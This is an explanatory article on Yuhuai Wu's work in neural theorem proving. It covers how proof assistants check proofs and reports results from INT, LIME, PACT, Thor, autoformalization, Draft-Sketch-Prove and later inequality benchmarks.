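# Yuhuai Wu's research program on machine reasoning and automated theorem proving

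## What Wu set out to build, and how computers check proofs

Yuhuai (Tony) Wu is a computer scientist who works on automated theorem proving, the effort to make computers find mathematical proofs by themselves. The first AI program in history was a theorem prover, the Logic Theorist that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described in 1956, according to *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024), an overview of the field. Wu applied neural networks to theorem proving, mostly from 2020 to 2023.

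On a University of Toronto homepage, Wu gives "building machines that can reason" as the main research interest, with mathematics as the starting point and "an automated mathematician" as the thing to build. Building a machine that can reason is the much broader goal. A program might prove theorems better than any person and still reason badly about a contract or a patient's symptoms. So an experiment that shows progress towards an automated mathematician may not show progress towards a machine that can reason more generally.

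Wu did a PhD at Toronto under Roger Grosse and Jimmy Ba and postdoctoral work at Stanford with Percy Liang and Jay McClelland, and worked at Google in N2Formal, a team led by Christian Szegedy. In July 2023 Wu and Szegedy joined the founding team of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Semafor's *Elon Musk threw nine figure promises at top AI researchers* reported at the time that a number of the recruits cared most about building an AI that could reason about the hardest problems in mathematics, and that Wu had told The New York Times of wanting to "solve mathematics". Wu led the reasoning team at xAI, according to Nolan's *X-odus* (2026). The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026) adds that Wu was also responsible for the company's foundation models and reported directly to Musk. Wu resigned in February 2026, shortly before Ba, who was also a co-founder.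 Neither gave a public reason, as Reuters noted in *Two co-founders of Elon Musk's xAI resign, joining exodus* (2026). In a farewell post, which Gizmodo printed in *Elon Musk's xAI Can't Stop Bleeding Cofounders*, Wu said about the future only that "a small team armed with AIs can move mountains", and did not name a new venture.

### What a proof assistant does

Mathematicians write proofs for other mathematicians and leave out whatever a trained reader can fill in. A formal proof includes every step, written in a language precise enough for a computer to check. People write formal proofs in programs called proof assistants. Isabelle and Lean matter most for Wu's work; others include Coq and HOL Light.

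A proof assistant has a small piece of trusted code, the kernel, which applies the rules of logic. Every theorem must pass the kernel before the system accepts it, as Jiang, Welleck and colleagues (2022) explain in *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*. Code outside the kernel can therefore have bugs, or a neural network can guess at proofs, without a false theorem entering the library. The miniature proof assistant that Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2020) built for algebra experiments in *INT* has a core of fewer than 200 lines.

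They illustrate it with the equation a + b + c = c + a + b, which is obvious to anyone who has been to school. A computer needs to know which facts make it true. By convention a + b + c means (a + b) + c, so the brackets have to be dealt with too. One way to prove it takes two steps:

| Proof step | Fact applied | What remains to be proved |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | none | (a + b) + c = (c + a) + b |
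| 1 | x + y = y + x, with a + b for x and c for y | c + (a + b) = (c + a) + b |
| 2 | x + (y + z) = (x + y) + z, with c, a and b | (c + a) + b = (c + a) + b |

After the second step, both sides are the same, and the assistant closes the proof. The proof state is the right-hand column together with any facts already available. A proof step is one instruction that changes that state. Lean users call this instruction a tactic, and the tactic used here rewrites part of the goal using a known equation.

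Not every step is a rewriting of this kind. In the INT assistant, a step names a rule and the expressions it applies to, and the rule has the form "if these assumptions hold, this conclusion follows". If the assumptions are already among the proven facts, the assistant adds the conclusion to them. If the conclusion is the goal, the assumptions still unproved become the new goal. For example, suppose the goal is x + d ≥ y + e, and d ≥ e is given. The rule for adding two inequalities would yield the goal if x ≥ y also held, so x ≥ y becomes the new goal. The proof is finished when the goal is empty or trivial.

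A valid step can be useless. Swapping a and b at the start of the example above gives (b + a) + c = (c + a) + b, which is true but no closer to the end of the proof. Even this toy goal allows six first steps with the two facts in the table, because the two sides of any of the four plus signs can be swapped and the brackets can be shifted on either side of the equation. A real library has thousands of facts, most of them irrelevant to the current goal. The kernel rejects wrong steps, but the person or model still has to choose a good one.

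For a long time, people formalized nearly all proofs by hand. *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) lists examples including the four color theorem, the Kepler conjecture on the packing of spheres, the odd-order theorem in algebra, and the correctness of an operating system's microkernel. Projects of this size typically take specialists many years. Fully automatic provers such as E and Vampire search without a person's guidance, but they work in a more restricted logic. Formalizing a proof gives near-certainty that it is correct. It also allows separate people or programs to solve pieces of a large proof and combine them with confidence, an advantage Hartnett describes in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*.

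The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot check that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. If somebody writes "less than" where the textbook has "at most", the proof assistant will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. This limit matters for everything Wu's group later did with translation. Isabelle also has keywords, "sorry" and "oops", that let a user leave a proof unfinished, so Jiang and colleagues had to discard any machine-written proof that contained them.

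### Language models as provers

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. This training needs no labels, so developers can use any text, and the large models of 2022 had learned from hundreds of billions of words. A user supplies an opening passage, called the prompt, and the model continues it. If the prompt contains a few worked examples of a task, such as English sentences with their French translations, followed by a new case, a large model will often do the task without further training.

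Formal proofs are text, so the same methods apply to them. In these years, systems usually gave the model the current proof state and had it generate the next proof step. The proof assistant ran the step and returned either an error or a new proof state, and the cycle repeated. Because any single guess might be useless, a search procedure kept several partial proofs and chose which to extend. Proving one theorem therefore took a great many calls to the model. Jiang and colleagues note that, to limit computation, the models in such systems had stayed below a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), while the largest general-purpose models they used had up to 175 billion.

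Training usually has two stages. Pre-training trains the network on broad or generic data, such as web pages and computer code. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller set of data from the task of interest, here proofs in Lean or Isabelle. Researchers hope that the network learns something in pre-training that is useful in fine-tuning. Wu returned in several papers to the question of what it learns and whether that counts as reasoning.

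Researchers pair such models with a proof assistant because a language model's mathematics can read well and be wrong, and nobody has a reliable way to find the faulty line automatically in an ordinary prose proof. Sean Welleck, a lead author on *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, still gives this reason in Carnegie Mellon University's *From Proof to Program* for the pairing, in which Lean verifies what the model proposes.

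A checked proof establishes that the theorem is true, but not how the model found the proof. A model that has trained on ten thousand rearrangements of three-term sums and then proves one more may have done little beyond matching a familiar pattern. If it can also handle a sum of eight terms, or an inequality that needs the same two facts in an unfamiliar combination, there is more reason to think it has learned how the facts work. Researchers use the term out-of-distribution generalization for success on problems that differ in kind from those seen in training. Much of machine learning assumes that test problems come from the same source as training problems. INT points out that theorem proving inherently violates this assumption, because the theorems worth proving differ substantially from the ones that already have proofs.

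### The shortage of formal data

The other obstacle they named in 2020 was a shortage of training data. Typical collections of formal mathematics then held between a few thousand and tens of thousands of theorems. The largest they knew of, IsarStep, had 143,000, but it was still far smaller than the datasets behind the breakthroughs in computer vision and language.

Two years later, formal proofs were still scarce. Wu and colleagues put the Archive of Formal Proofs, one of the largest formal libraries, written for Isabelle, at 180 megabytes. Even if Codex, OpenAI's language model for computer code, had been trained on all of it, the Archive would have made up at most 0.18% of the training data. A few months later, *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* gave the size of the largest formal corpus, also in Isabelle, as "less than 0.6 GB". The two figures need not conflict, since the second is an upper bound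 and may cover more than the Archive, and both are tiny by the standards of language models. In 2023 the Rutgers mathematician Alex Kontorovich gave Semafor a similar estimate of about 10 million lines in all formal languages combined.

Besides being small, the Isabelle libraries seldom explained their theorems in English. Programmers routinely describe in English what a piece of code does, right beside the code, and a model trained on enough of it learns how the two correspond. Some Isabelle files contain comments, but these tend to describe the file's general subject rather than individual theorems. A model in 2022 could therefore have been trained on a lot of mathematics in English and a little in Isabelle, but on almost no theorems written in both.

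Paying people to write more formal proofs would not easily fix this. A company that needs a million labeled photographs can hire people with no special training to label them, but very few people can write formal proofs, and they work slowly. Jiang and colleagues therefore regarded any large annotation effort as unrealistic. Ordinary mathematics, meanwhile, was abundant in textbooks, papers and web forums, but in a form that no proof assistant could process.

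### The papers and Wu's part in them

Wu's early work was mostly unrelated to machine reasoning or theorem proving. *Publication*, the full list on Wu's homepage, starts with a 2014 paper on cutting up polygons, followed by work on training neural networks and on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward. Theorem proving first appears in 2020. The papers from then on can be read as successive ways around the shortage of data, though they overlap in time and Wu's share in them varies widely. In machine learning papers, the first author has usually done the most work and the last author has supervised it. Stars by authors' names mark equal contributions.

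INT (2020) gets around the shortage by generating its own problems. Wu and Albert Jiang are joint first authors, followed by Wu's advisers, Ba and Grosse. LIME (2021) pre-trains a model on artificial symbol-manipulation tasks before training it on any mathematics; Wu is first of six authors. Later work used real libraries. PACT, which appeared at a conference in 2022, extracts additional training material from existing human-written Lean proofs. Wu is third of five authors, after Jesse Michael Han and Jason Rute.

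In March 2022, Wu and Eric Zelikman, as joint first authors, released STaR, in which a language model learns from its own written-out reasoning without a proof assistant. Two papers on Isabelle followed in May. Thor uses an existing tool to find useful known facts, and Wu is seventh of its eight authors. The autoformalization paper uses a language model to translate ordinary mathematics into Isabelle, and Wu is first of its seven authors and the corresponding author. Minerva, a Google language model that answers mathematical questions in ordinary prose, came out in June, with Wu eleventh of fourteen authors. *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, released late that year and presented at a conference in 2023, extends autoformalization from statements to proofs. Jiang, Welleck and Jin Peng Zhou are its joint first authors, and Wu and Guillaume Lample of Meta are marked as equal senior authors.

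Other researchers share the credit for this work. Jiang is a leading author on three of these papers and second on the autoformalization paper. Wenda Li, of the University of Cambridge, worked on LIME, Thor, the autoformalization paper and *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*. The case for using neural networks to get formal data from ordinary mathematics goes back to a position paper that Szegedy published in 2020, two years before Wu's group tried it with large language models. Semafor also used the phrase "automated mathematician" for the aim of the Google project that Szegedy led.

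## Controlled tests on synthetic problems

Wu first worked around the shortage of formal proofs by having a computer generate training problems. Generated problems also let researchers change a theorem's subject, its length or the facts it needs while holding the other two fixed. In a human-written library, a new theorem may differ from the training theorems in all three at once, so it is hard to tell why a prover fails on it.

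### INT: theorems grown from a = a

INT produces equations and inequalities together with their proofs. Applying axioms at random often yields theorems with short proofs, so Wu and colleagues wrote rules for each axiom that take a true statement and make it more complicated. The user supplies a list of axioms, called an axiom order, and the program works through it. Their example begins with a = a:

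| Step | Axiom | Statement after the step |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | none | a = a |
| 1 | Brackets in a sum can move | a + (b + c) = (a + b) + c |
| 2 | Terms in a sum can swap | a + (b + c) = (b + a) + c |
| 3 | If x = y, then x ≥ y | a + (b + c) ≥ (b + a) + c |
| 4 | Two inequalities can be added | (a + (b + c)) + d ≥ ((b + a) + c) + e |

Step 4 adds a second inequality to the first, so the program introduces d ≥ e as an assumption of the theorem. The finished problem is to prove a + (b + c) + d ≥ (b + a) + c + e, given d ≥ e. The program's record of the steps is also a proof, but at test time the prover receives only the finished problem.

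For each experiment, the group generated 1.5 million problems, trained networks to imitate the recorded proofs, and tested them on sets of 1,000 other theorems. Most of the comparisons are between a transformer and a graph neural network. The transformer, the design used in modern language models, reads the formula as a string of characters. The graph neural network receives it as a diagram of which operation applies to which terms, and can choose only valid moves.

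INT measures six kinds of generalization. The mildest is to new theorems generated with the same settings as the training problems. There, success rates on training and test problems differed by 2% at most, and transformers proved 15.3% more of the test theorems on average than graph networks. The other five change something about the test problems:

- more complicated starting expressions, such as (a + (b + c))² where training had (a + b)²
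- familiar axioms in an unfamiliar order
- new combinations of familiar axioms
- more or fewer different axioms per proof
- longer or shorter proofs

Provers trained on few axiom orders did much worse on theorems built from new orders. Transformers trained on 100 orders proved 93.2% of theorems of the type they had trained on, but 10.0% of those built from new orders. Graph networks fell from 87.6% to 21.1%. Both had trained on 1.5 million problems, so they lacked variety rather than data. With 5,000 orders in training, transformers proved 91.8% of the new-order theorems and graph networks proved 74.7%. Training on more combinations of axioms also helped with new combinations. Transformers trained on 25 combinations proved 96.1% of theorems with familiar combinations and 29.3% of those with new ones, while transformers trained on 300 proved 94.4% and 91.3%.

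The extra variety may have taught the transformers a more general method, but it also makes the test easier, because with 5,000 orders in training, a new order is more likely to resemble an old one. The test with more complicated starting expressions gives some reason to be cautious about concluding that they learned a more general method. Replacing b with (b + c) changes neither the axioms nor the number of steps, and a person would hardly notice the difference. Yet the transformers' success fell by 25.6% on average when the starting expressions contained one operation instead of none, while the graph networks' success never fell by more than 3%.

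Both designs completed fewer proofs when the test problems required more steps. Networks trained on three-step proofs completed 18.8% fewer proofs for each added step, compared with 5.7% fewer for networks trained on seven-step proofs.

The group also combined the graph networks with Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the game-playing program AlphaZero, which explores many possible continuations before choosing a move. A proof state in INT can offer up to 1.3 million moves, too many to explore, so the search covered only the 18 axioms and the trained network filled in the terms. Search raised the success rate of the agent trained on seven-step proofs from 69% to 90%, averaged over theorems of three, five and seven steps. For an agent trained only on three-step proofs, it raised the success rate on seven-step theorems from 25% to 40%. Some of the apparent poor generalization therefore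 came from committing to the network's first guess when it could have produced a better one.

It is unclear how far these results apply to real mathematics. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a hand-coded program might do well on INT and fail on real theorems. They call the benchmark "instrumental", meaning a tool for diagnosing provers, and advise using it alongside human-written libraries.

INT cites GPT-f in response to the charge that synthetic theorems are unrealistic. GPT-f is an OpenAI prover that Polu and Sutskever (2020) described in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*. It works in Metamath, a formal system whose proof steps are very small. INT reports that making 1% of the training data synthetic led to 2.3% more proofs. This gain is in percentage points, since in the original figures a model with 700 million parameters went from proving 40.28% of the validation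 theorems to 42.56%. A model with 160 million parameters gained only 0.67 points, and raising the synthetic share to 5% made results worse.

Only 100 of the 400 synthetic proofs came from a generator modeled on INT's, and those were all equations. The other 300 were arithmetic with long numbers. Polu and Sutskever did not report results with the 100 alone, so their results don't show how much of the 2.3 points came from INT's method. The synthetic proofs clearly helped on problems of their own kind, since the larger model's success rate on new equations from the INT-style generator rose from 7% to 82%. These results support INT's realism much less strongly than the one-line summary suggests.

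### LIME: practice with meaningless symbols

INT uses algebra problems, but the next project, *LIME* (Wu, Rabe and colleagues, 2021), removed the mathematics to test whether a network could learn habits useful for reasoning before it learned any facts. Its design draws on the logician Charles Peirce, who held that there are exactly three kinds of reasoning. The paper illustrates them with a bag of beans. The rule is that all the beans in this bag are white, the case is that these beans are from this bag, and the result is that these beans are white. Deduction infers the result from the rule and the case. Abduction infers the case from the rule and the result: the beans are white, so they probably came from the bag. Induction infers the rule from the case and the result.

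LIME turns deduction, abduction and induction into string manipulation tasks. The rule is a random string such as `A*A+B=C`, in which capital letters are placeholders. The case lists their substitutions, `{A: a, B: b, C: d+e}`. Applying these to the rule gives the result, `a*a+b=d+e`. In the deduction task, the model receives the rule and the case and must produce the result. In the abduction task, it receives the rule and the result and must work out what each capital letter stood for. In the induction task, it receives the case and the result and must recover the rule.

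The plus sign here does not mean addition. The program draws new symbols for every example, so the model cannot memorize anything about any particular symbol. When the group moved the model to real mathematics, they also discarded the part that stores information about individual symbols.

Their main test was IsarStep, a benchmark that Li, Yu and colleagues (2020), with Wu as one of four authors, had built from human-written Isabelle proofs. The model is given part of a proof with one intermediate claim missing and must supply it. For example, in the standard proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, the missing claim is that a is even, which links the line 2b² = a² to a later line, a = 2c for some whole number c. IsarStep has 820,000 training examples and 5,000 test examples, and an answer counts as correct only if it matches the human author's line exactly.

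LIME pre-training took about two hours on a single graphics processor (GPU), or 2.5% of the computation that the IsarStep training then needed. The group compared it with other kinds of pre-training:

| Pre-training before IsarStep | Missing claims reproduced exactly |
|---|---|
| None | 20.4% |
| English–German translation | 17.2% |
| Metamath proof steps | 23.1% |
| LIME, the three tasks mixed | 26.9% |
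| Rewriting strings in one to five steps | 28.6% |

The translation and Metamath runs each used 40 times as much computation as LIME. In one Lean test, the model had to write out the next lemma (a smaller result used in a proof), which had never appeared in training. The mixed tasks raised accuracy on this test from 15.8% to 29.8%. Accuracy on Metamath rose only slightly, from 67.7% to 69.1%. Metamath's tiny steps are more predictable, so the model already did well without pre-training.

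Because the strings mean nothing, the improvement cannot come from mathematical facts absorbed in pre-training. This would be difficult to show with web text, which mixes facts with habits of reasoning. It is less clear what the model did learn. The best score in the table came from a rewriting task modeled on proof assistants, which has no counterpart in Peirce's deduction, induction and abduction. The group also wrote that they did not expect the model to learn exactly these three types of reasoning, which had served "only as an inspiration".

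LIME did not prove any theorems either. All its scores are for matching a piece of text, which can underrate or overrate a model's usefulness. A model may write a valid claim that differs from the human author's. When Li and colleagues used automatic provers to look for valid alternatives, the ordinary transformer's score rose from 20.4% to 25.2%. A correct claim may also be of little use to a prover. About 3,000 of the test examples had a gap that the automatic provers could not close by themselves. Claims from the best IsarStep model, a transformer redesigned for the task, allowed them to close 61 of these gaps.

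Despite the translation result, pre-training on ordinary language can help a model learn formal proof. A year earlier, Polu and Sutskever's 700-million-parameter model had proved 31.58% of the Metamath theorems when trained from scratch, 39.61% after pre-training on general web text, and 42.56% after further pre-training on mathematical text and code. Their models were much larger than those in the translation test and were trained on far more text, and their score counted completed proofs.

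### Simpler tasks with nearly the same effect

If LIME works because its tasks resemble reasoning, a task that requires no reasoning should help much less. Wu, Li and Liang (2022) tested this in *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*. They evaluated a small transformer with 60 million parameters on six tasks: summarizing news, answering questions about a passage, translating Java code into C#, predicting which chemicals react to give a product, and turning questions or commands into a logical form (two tasks).

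They measured how much of the benefit of ordinary pre-training on web text each substitute could provide. On summarization, for example, the network scored 18.9 with no pre-training, 33.2 with LIME and 35.8 with ordinary pre-training, so LIME provided 85% of the benefit. Averaged over all six tasks, it provided 67%.

In a task called Set, the model copies a string but leaves out repeated symbols, so "a a c b a b" becomes "a c b". This task gave 65%, compared with 46% for copying the string unchanged.

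They then recorded only the average and spread of each block of parameters in a network pre-trained on Set, and filled a new network with random numbers that had the same averages and spreads. The new network had none of what the first had learned about repeated symbols, but it still got 39% of the benefit. Lowering the starting value of a single type of parameter, the one that rescales the signal before each attention layer, gave 21%. A good part of LIME's effect in these tests apparently came from leaving the network in a state from which it trains more smoothly.

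Wu and colleagues also withdrew the claim that LIME takes little computation. Pre-training on Wikipedia for 10,000 steps provided 77% of the benefit, more than 30,000 steps of LIME did, and they saw "no evidence" that synthetic tasks saved computation.

None of the six tasks was theorem proving, however. The obvious experiment would be to pre-train on Set or plain copying and then test on IsarStep. If copying gave most of the improvement there too, there would be little reason left to think that LIME teaches habits of reasoning. Until someone does this, the 2022 results cast doubt on that idea but don't refute it.

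Researchers have since adapted the method into a brief warm-up before ordinary pre-training. Liangze Jiang, Zachary Shinnick and colleagues reported in *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) that starting with abstract, computer-generated strings improved models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, even when the strings made up only 0.1–0.3% of the data. The models needed 55% as much natural-language text to reach the same prediction error, 67% as much code, or 86% as much informal mathematics.

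### Later provers on composed inequalities

By 2025, language models trained on Lean could prove competition problems far beyond anything in INT. In *Ineq-Comp*, Zhao, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models could also handle simple combinations of what they had already learned, similar to INT's tests on new combinations of axioms. They began with 75 inequalities that follow from standard results and changed each in two ways. For example, with positive numbers, multiplying x² + y² ≥ 2xy by a copy of itself in new variables gives (x² + y²)(z² + w²) ≥ 4xyzw, and replacing each variable by its square root gives x + y ≥ 2√(xy). Anyone who can prove the original should find both easy.

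The provers often did not. The table gives the share of problems solved within 3,200 attempts, for 25 originals that rest on the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means (AM–GM):

| Prover | Original | Two copies combined | Variables replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 60% | 4% | 24% |
| Kimina-Prover 7B | 80% | 44% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 96% | 84% | 76% |

DeepSeek's developers had trained their model to split problems into parts, which may explain why it lost the least when two copies of a problem were combined. It lost 20 points when the variables were replaced, more than the 16 that Kimina-Prover lost. DeepSeek's model solved 22 of 100 harder problems, each combining two different originals, within 128 attempts. Each of the other provers that write a whole proof at once solved fewer than eight.

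OpenAI's general-purpose model o3 could break down and solve such problems in ordinary prose, so the difficulty was specific to writing formal proofs. The provers often named the right inequality in their comments, but then wrote Lean code that didn't use it and instead attempted to reduce everything to a sum of squares.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that composition itself is the weakness, because models still struggled when the prompt included a complete proof of the original problem. But their figures are mixed. With the proof in the prompt, the general-purpose model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B solved 16% of the doubled AM–GM problems, slightly below its 19.2% without the proof. On doubled problems based on the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its success rate rose from 32.6% to 84% with the proof. On those problems, the model seems to have been held back more by lacking a formal proof of the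 original than by an inability to use it twice.

They also fine-tuned Goedel-Prover on about 8,000 proofs of composed problems. Its score on doubled AM–GM problems rose from 4% to 56%, but it barely improved on problems built from other inequalities. All 8,000 proofs came from the same 25 originals. As with INT, where 1.5 million problems could come from only 100 axiom orders, the number of examples did not make up for the lack of variety.

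Provers were still sensitive to wording in 2026. In *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) rewrote problems from miniF2F, a benchmark of 488 competition-level problems, without changing their meaning. Reordering the parts of a statement or doing a little algebra on it could turn a theorem that a prover nearly always proved into one that it almost never did. Spreading the same number of attempts over several rewritten versions increased the number of theorems proved, so the provers could evidently find proofs that they missed under some wordings.

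The provers tested in Ineq-Comp are now old, and most were small. In October 2026, He, Li and colleagues (2026) presented *IneqAgent*, which pairs a general-purpose language model with a tree search over intermediate lemmas and with algebra programs that look for exact certificates, such as sums of squares. It solved 46 of the 50 contest and textbook inequalities in Ineq-Comp, where DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved nine. Most of the progress came from the language model. Across all four benchmarks in the study, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 168 of 186 problems just by writing proofs and revising them in response to Lean's error messages, and the full system solved 175.

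He and colleagues did not test the system on Ineq-Comp's composed problems. A high score on contest problems does not show that it would also solve the composed ones, because the provers of 2025 did worse on the 100 mixed problems than on the contest problems.

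## Tests in which a proof assistant checks the result

LIME measured how often a model reproduced a human author's text. In most of the later projects, Wu and his co-authors counted theorems whose proofs Lean or Isabelle had accepted, which excluded proofs that only looked right. But the score also depends on the search, the built-in automation and the number of attempts, so working out the language model's contribution takes care.

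### PACT: more training data from existing proofs

A person proving a theorem in Lean writes tactics. Running them produces a proof term, a single expression that spells out every inference, and the kernel checks this term rather than the tactics. A one-word tactic can produce a long proof term, because the tactic may search for the missing steps. Lean therefore stores far more detail than people type.

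*Proof Artifact Co-Training for Theorem Proving with Language Models* (Han, Rute and colleagues, 2021) introduced PACT, a method for extracting training data from proof terms. For each piece of a proof term, a program records what the piece proves, which assumptions are available there, and which library facts it uses. Nine training tasks are built from these records. In some, the piece is hidden, and the model has to predict either the piece itself or what it must prove. In others, the model predicts the next lemma from the goal and the assumptions, or a theorem's name from its statement. The group mixed these tasks with the ordinary one of predicting the human author's next tactic.

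The system uses best-first search, which ranks partial proofs in a queue by the scores attached to the model's suggestions and always extends the one at the top. Each tactic that runs without an error adds a new partial proof to the queue. The search stops when a proof is complete, when the queue is empty, or after 512 rounds or ten minutes.

A model trained only on human tactics proved 32.2% of 3,071 theorems held out from training. With the nine tasks mixed into its training, it proved 48.4%. The tasks helped less when they came before the training on tactics (44.0%). Part of the benefit was that the model could train for much longer before it began to memorize the human tactics. That can't be the whole explanation, since a standard remedy for memorization, used without the extra tasks, gave only 33.6%.

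Han and colleagues contrast their PACT tasks, which come from human proofs, with LIME's purely synthetic ones. Real proofs evidently make good training data, but the result is harder to interpret because PACT's tasks, unlike LIME's meaningless strings, contain many facts about Lean's library. The model may have improved largely by learning the library better.

The group also tested the model on 2,807 theorems that people added to the library in the five weeks after the data was collected. It proved 37.1% of them, though many involved definitions that were not in its training data. This is some evidence of out-of-distribution generalization, but a larger share of the new theorems were easy. A simple search through a fixed list of tactics, with no neural network, proved 21.8% of them, compared with 9.9% of the original test set. The gap between the model and this search was 15.3 percentage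 points on the new theorems, down from 38.5 on the original test set.

### Thor: learning when to call a hammer

A prover like PACT's must name any library fact it needs. Finding the right facts is called premise selection, and language models were bad at it. The Archive of Formal Proofs has more than 200,000 theorems, but the models of 2022 could usually read only a few thousand characters at a time. In *Thor*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2022) found that 28.2% of their model's steps that used no library facts advanced the proof, compared with only 1.9% of the steps that used some.

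Isabelle's tool for this is Sledgehammer, the best-known hammer. It selects a few hundred facts that look relevant and translates them, together with the goal, into the simpler logic of automatic provers. If one of these provers finds a proof, Sledgehammer uses the facts from that proof to rebuild it inside Isabelle, where the kernel checks it.

Thor's language model learns when to call Sledgehammer. In the proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, for example, one step is to infer that a is even from 2b² = a². The library proof justifies this step with a command that Sledgehammer found, which names two facts about odd and even numbers. In Thor's training data, a marker meaning "call the hammer" replaces that command. When the model produces the marker during a test, the system runs Sledgehammer on the current proof state. Any other output goes to Isabelle as an ordinary proof step.

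The group tested Thor on 3,000 theorems from the Archive. They compared it with LISA, a smaller language model for Isabelle that Jiang, Li, Han and Wu had built in 2021:

| Prover | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| LISA | 33.2% |
| Sledgehammer alone | 25.7% |
| Language model alone | 39.0% |
| Language model and Sledgehammer, results pooled | 48.8% |
| Thor | 57.0% |

Thor does better than the pooled results because it uses both tools within one proof. In one case, the model set up an induction on a tree and simplified the result, and Sledgehammer completed the proof.

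Training with the marker made little difference. The group also trained a model on the original commands, including fact names, and ran Sledgehammer whenever the model wrote one of the commands that only Sledgehammer produces. This version proved 55.4%. Most of Thor's improvement therefore came from being able to call Sledgehammer in the middle of a proof. That is useful for building an automated mathematician, but it doesn't show that the language model had become better at reasoning.

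*Magnushammer* (Mikuła, Tworkowski and colleagues, 2024, with Wu as last author) replaced Sledgehammer with a neural network trained to select facts. The network represents the proof state and each available fact, typically 30,000 to 50,000 in total, as lists of numbers, and keeps the 1,024 facts whose lists are most similar to the proof state's. It then reranks these facts in a slower pass that processes each one together with the proof state. Isabelle tries standard tactics with the top-ranked facts. Using this method inside Thor raised the success rate from 57.0% to 71.0%. The comparison is slightly uncertain, because Mikuła and colleagues describe the test as 1,000 problems, not 3,000, and report a success rate of 38.3% for Sledgehammer alone, not 25.7%.

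### Translating problems to get more theorems

PACT and Thor learned from proofs that people had already formalized. Han and colleagues pointed out that a prover that trains on a fixed library will eventually run out of new theorems to learn from. In 2022, Wu and colleagues tried to get more theorems by autoformalization, using Codex and Google's language model PaLM to translate competition problems into Isabelle.

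One of their examples is a problem from the 1987 International Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for a proof that no function f from the set of non-negative integers into itself satisfies f(f(n)) = n + 1987 for all n. Codex translated it perfectly, writing a theorem about a function `f` of type `nat ⇒ nat`, with the assumption `∀n. f (f n) = n + 1987` and the conclusion `False`. Codex had to restate "there is no such function" as "assuming such a function leads to a contradiction", and to infer the function's type from the words "into itself". The prompt contained only two worked examples, both much more literal. The group searched the web for the translation and found no copy, though they could not inspect Codex's training data.

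They then checked Codex's translations of 150 problems by hand and found 38 (25.3%) perfect. The most common error was failing to match an ordinary term to Isabelle's definition. In a problem about a linear function, for example, Codex wrote `linear f` as if Isabelle already had a suitable definition by that name. It did worse on more advanced mathematics. When translating the statement that any product of compact spaces is compact, it confused products of spaces with other kinds of product.

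Even so, the translations were useful for training. The group used expert iteration, in which a prover trains repeatedly on correct proofs it has found itself. An earlier project at OpenAI had relied on people to formalize the problems. This time Codex translated 3,908 problems, and 3,363 of the translations were valid Isabelle syntax. Thor proved 782 of them. The group added these proofs to the original training data and fine-tuned Thor again, after which it proved 1,011. They then repeated the training with the larger set of proofs.

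Thor's success rate on the 244 test problems of miniF2F rose from 29.9% to 34.0% after the first round and to 35.2% after the second, an overall gain of 13 problems.

Isabelle checked Thor's proofs, but not the translations. If the 150 checked by hand were typical, around 70% of the 3,363 theorems were mistranslated. The share among the theorems that Thor proved could be higher or lower, since a mistake can make a theorem false or trivially easy. Many of the training theorems were probably mistranslated but still useful, because their proofs were correct. The mistranslations did not inflate the test score, since people had written the formal statements in miniF2F.

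### Draft, Sketch, and Prove

*Draft, Sketch, and Prove* extended the work from translating statements to translating proofs. A person states the theorem in Isabelle, and the system has to prove it with help from a proof in ordinary language. One example is to show that 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 for every real number a.

The draft is the ordinary proof, written by a person or a language model. It is enough to show that 28a² − 10a + 1 is never negative. A square is never negative, so (a − 5/28)² ≥ 0. Expanding this and multiplying by 28 gives 28a² − 10a + 25/28 ≥ 0. Since 25/28 is less than 1, the result follows.

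Codex then turns the draft into a sketch, an Isabelle proof that states the intermediate claims without justifying them. Here the sketch contains the expanded square, the inequality that follows, and the inequality after multiplying by 28, each next to the draft sentence it came from. Codex's prompt includes three worked examples.

Finally, an automatic prover tries to close each gap, first with 11 common tactics and then with Sledgehammer. If it closes them all, Isabelle checks the complete proof against the original theorem. A bad translation of the draft can make the attempt fail, but it cannot make Isabelle accept a proof of a different theorem.

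With up to 100 sketches per problem, the method gave these results on the miniF2F test problems:

| Method | Problems proved |
|---|---|
| Sledgehammer and the 11 tactics, no sketch | 20.9% |
| Thor | 29.9% |
| Thor after training on translated problems | 35.2% |
| Codex writes complete proofs from human drafts | 30.3% |
| Sketches without drafts | 34.0% |
| Sketches from model-written drafts | 38.9% |
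| Sketches from human drafts | 39.3% |

The main result is the rise in problems solved from 51 (20.9%) to 96 (39.3%). The method solved 83 using sketches without any draft, so most of the gain came from having Codex break the problem into steps. Human drafts added 13 problems, and the full method solved ten more than the best earlier prover for Isabelle. Drafts by Google's Minerva model were almost as useful as human ones.

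A faulty draft could still lead to a valid formal proof. Jiang and colleagues examined 50 of Minerva's drafts behind valid formal proofs and found mistakes in 21. Five of the 21 were nonsense that restated the conclusion. In 13 of the 21 cases, the sketch mostly did not follow the draft, and the automatic prover could find a proof by itself. In the other eight, Codex left out the mistakes or corrected them.

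### Benchmarks and formalization since 2025

Provers have now solved nearly all of miniF2F. *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of the field by Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), reports that one Lean prover, Seed-Prover, solved 243 of the 244 test problems. *Numina Fuse* (2026) lists five provers that had solved all 672 Lean problems in PutnamBench, a harder benchmark drawn from an undergraduate competition, by September 2026.

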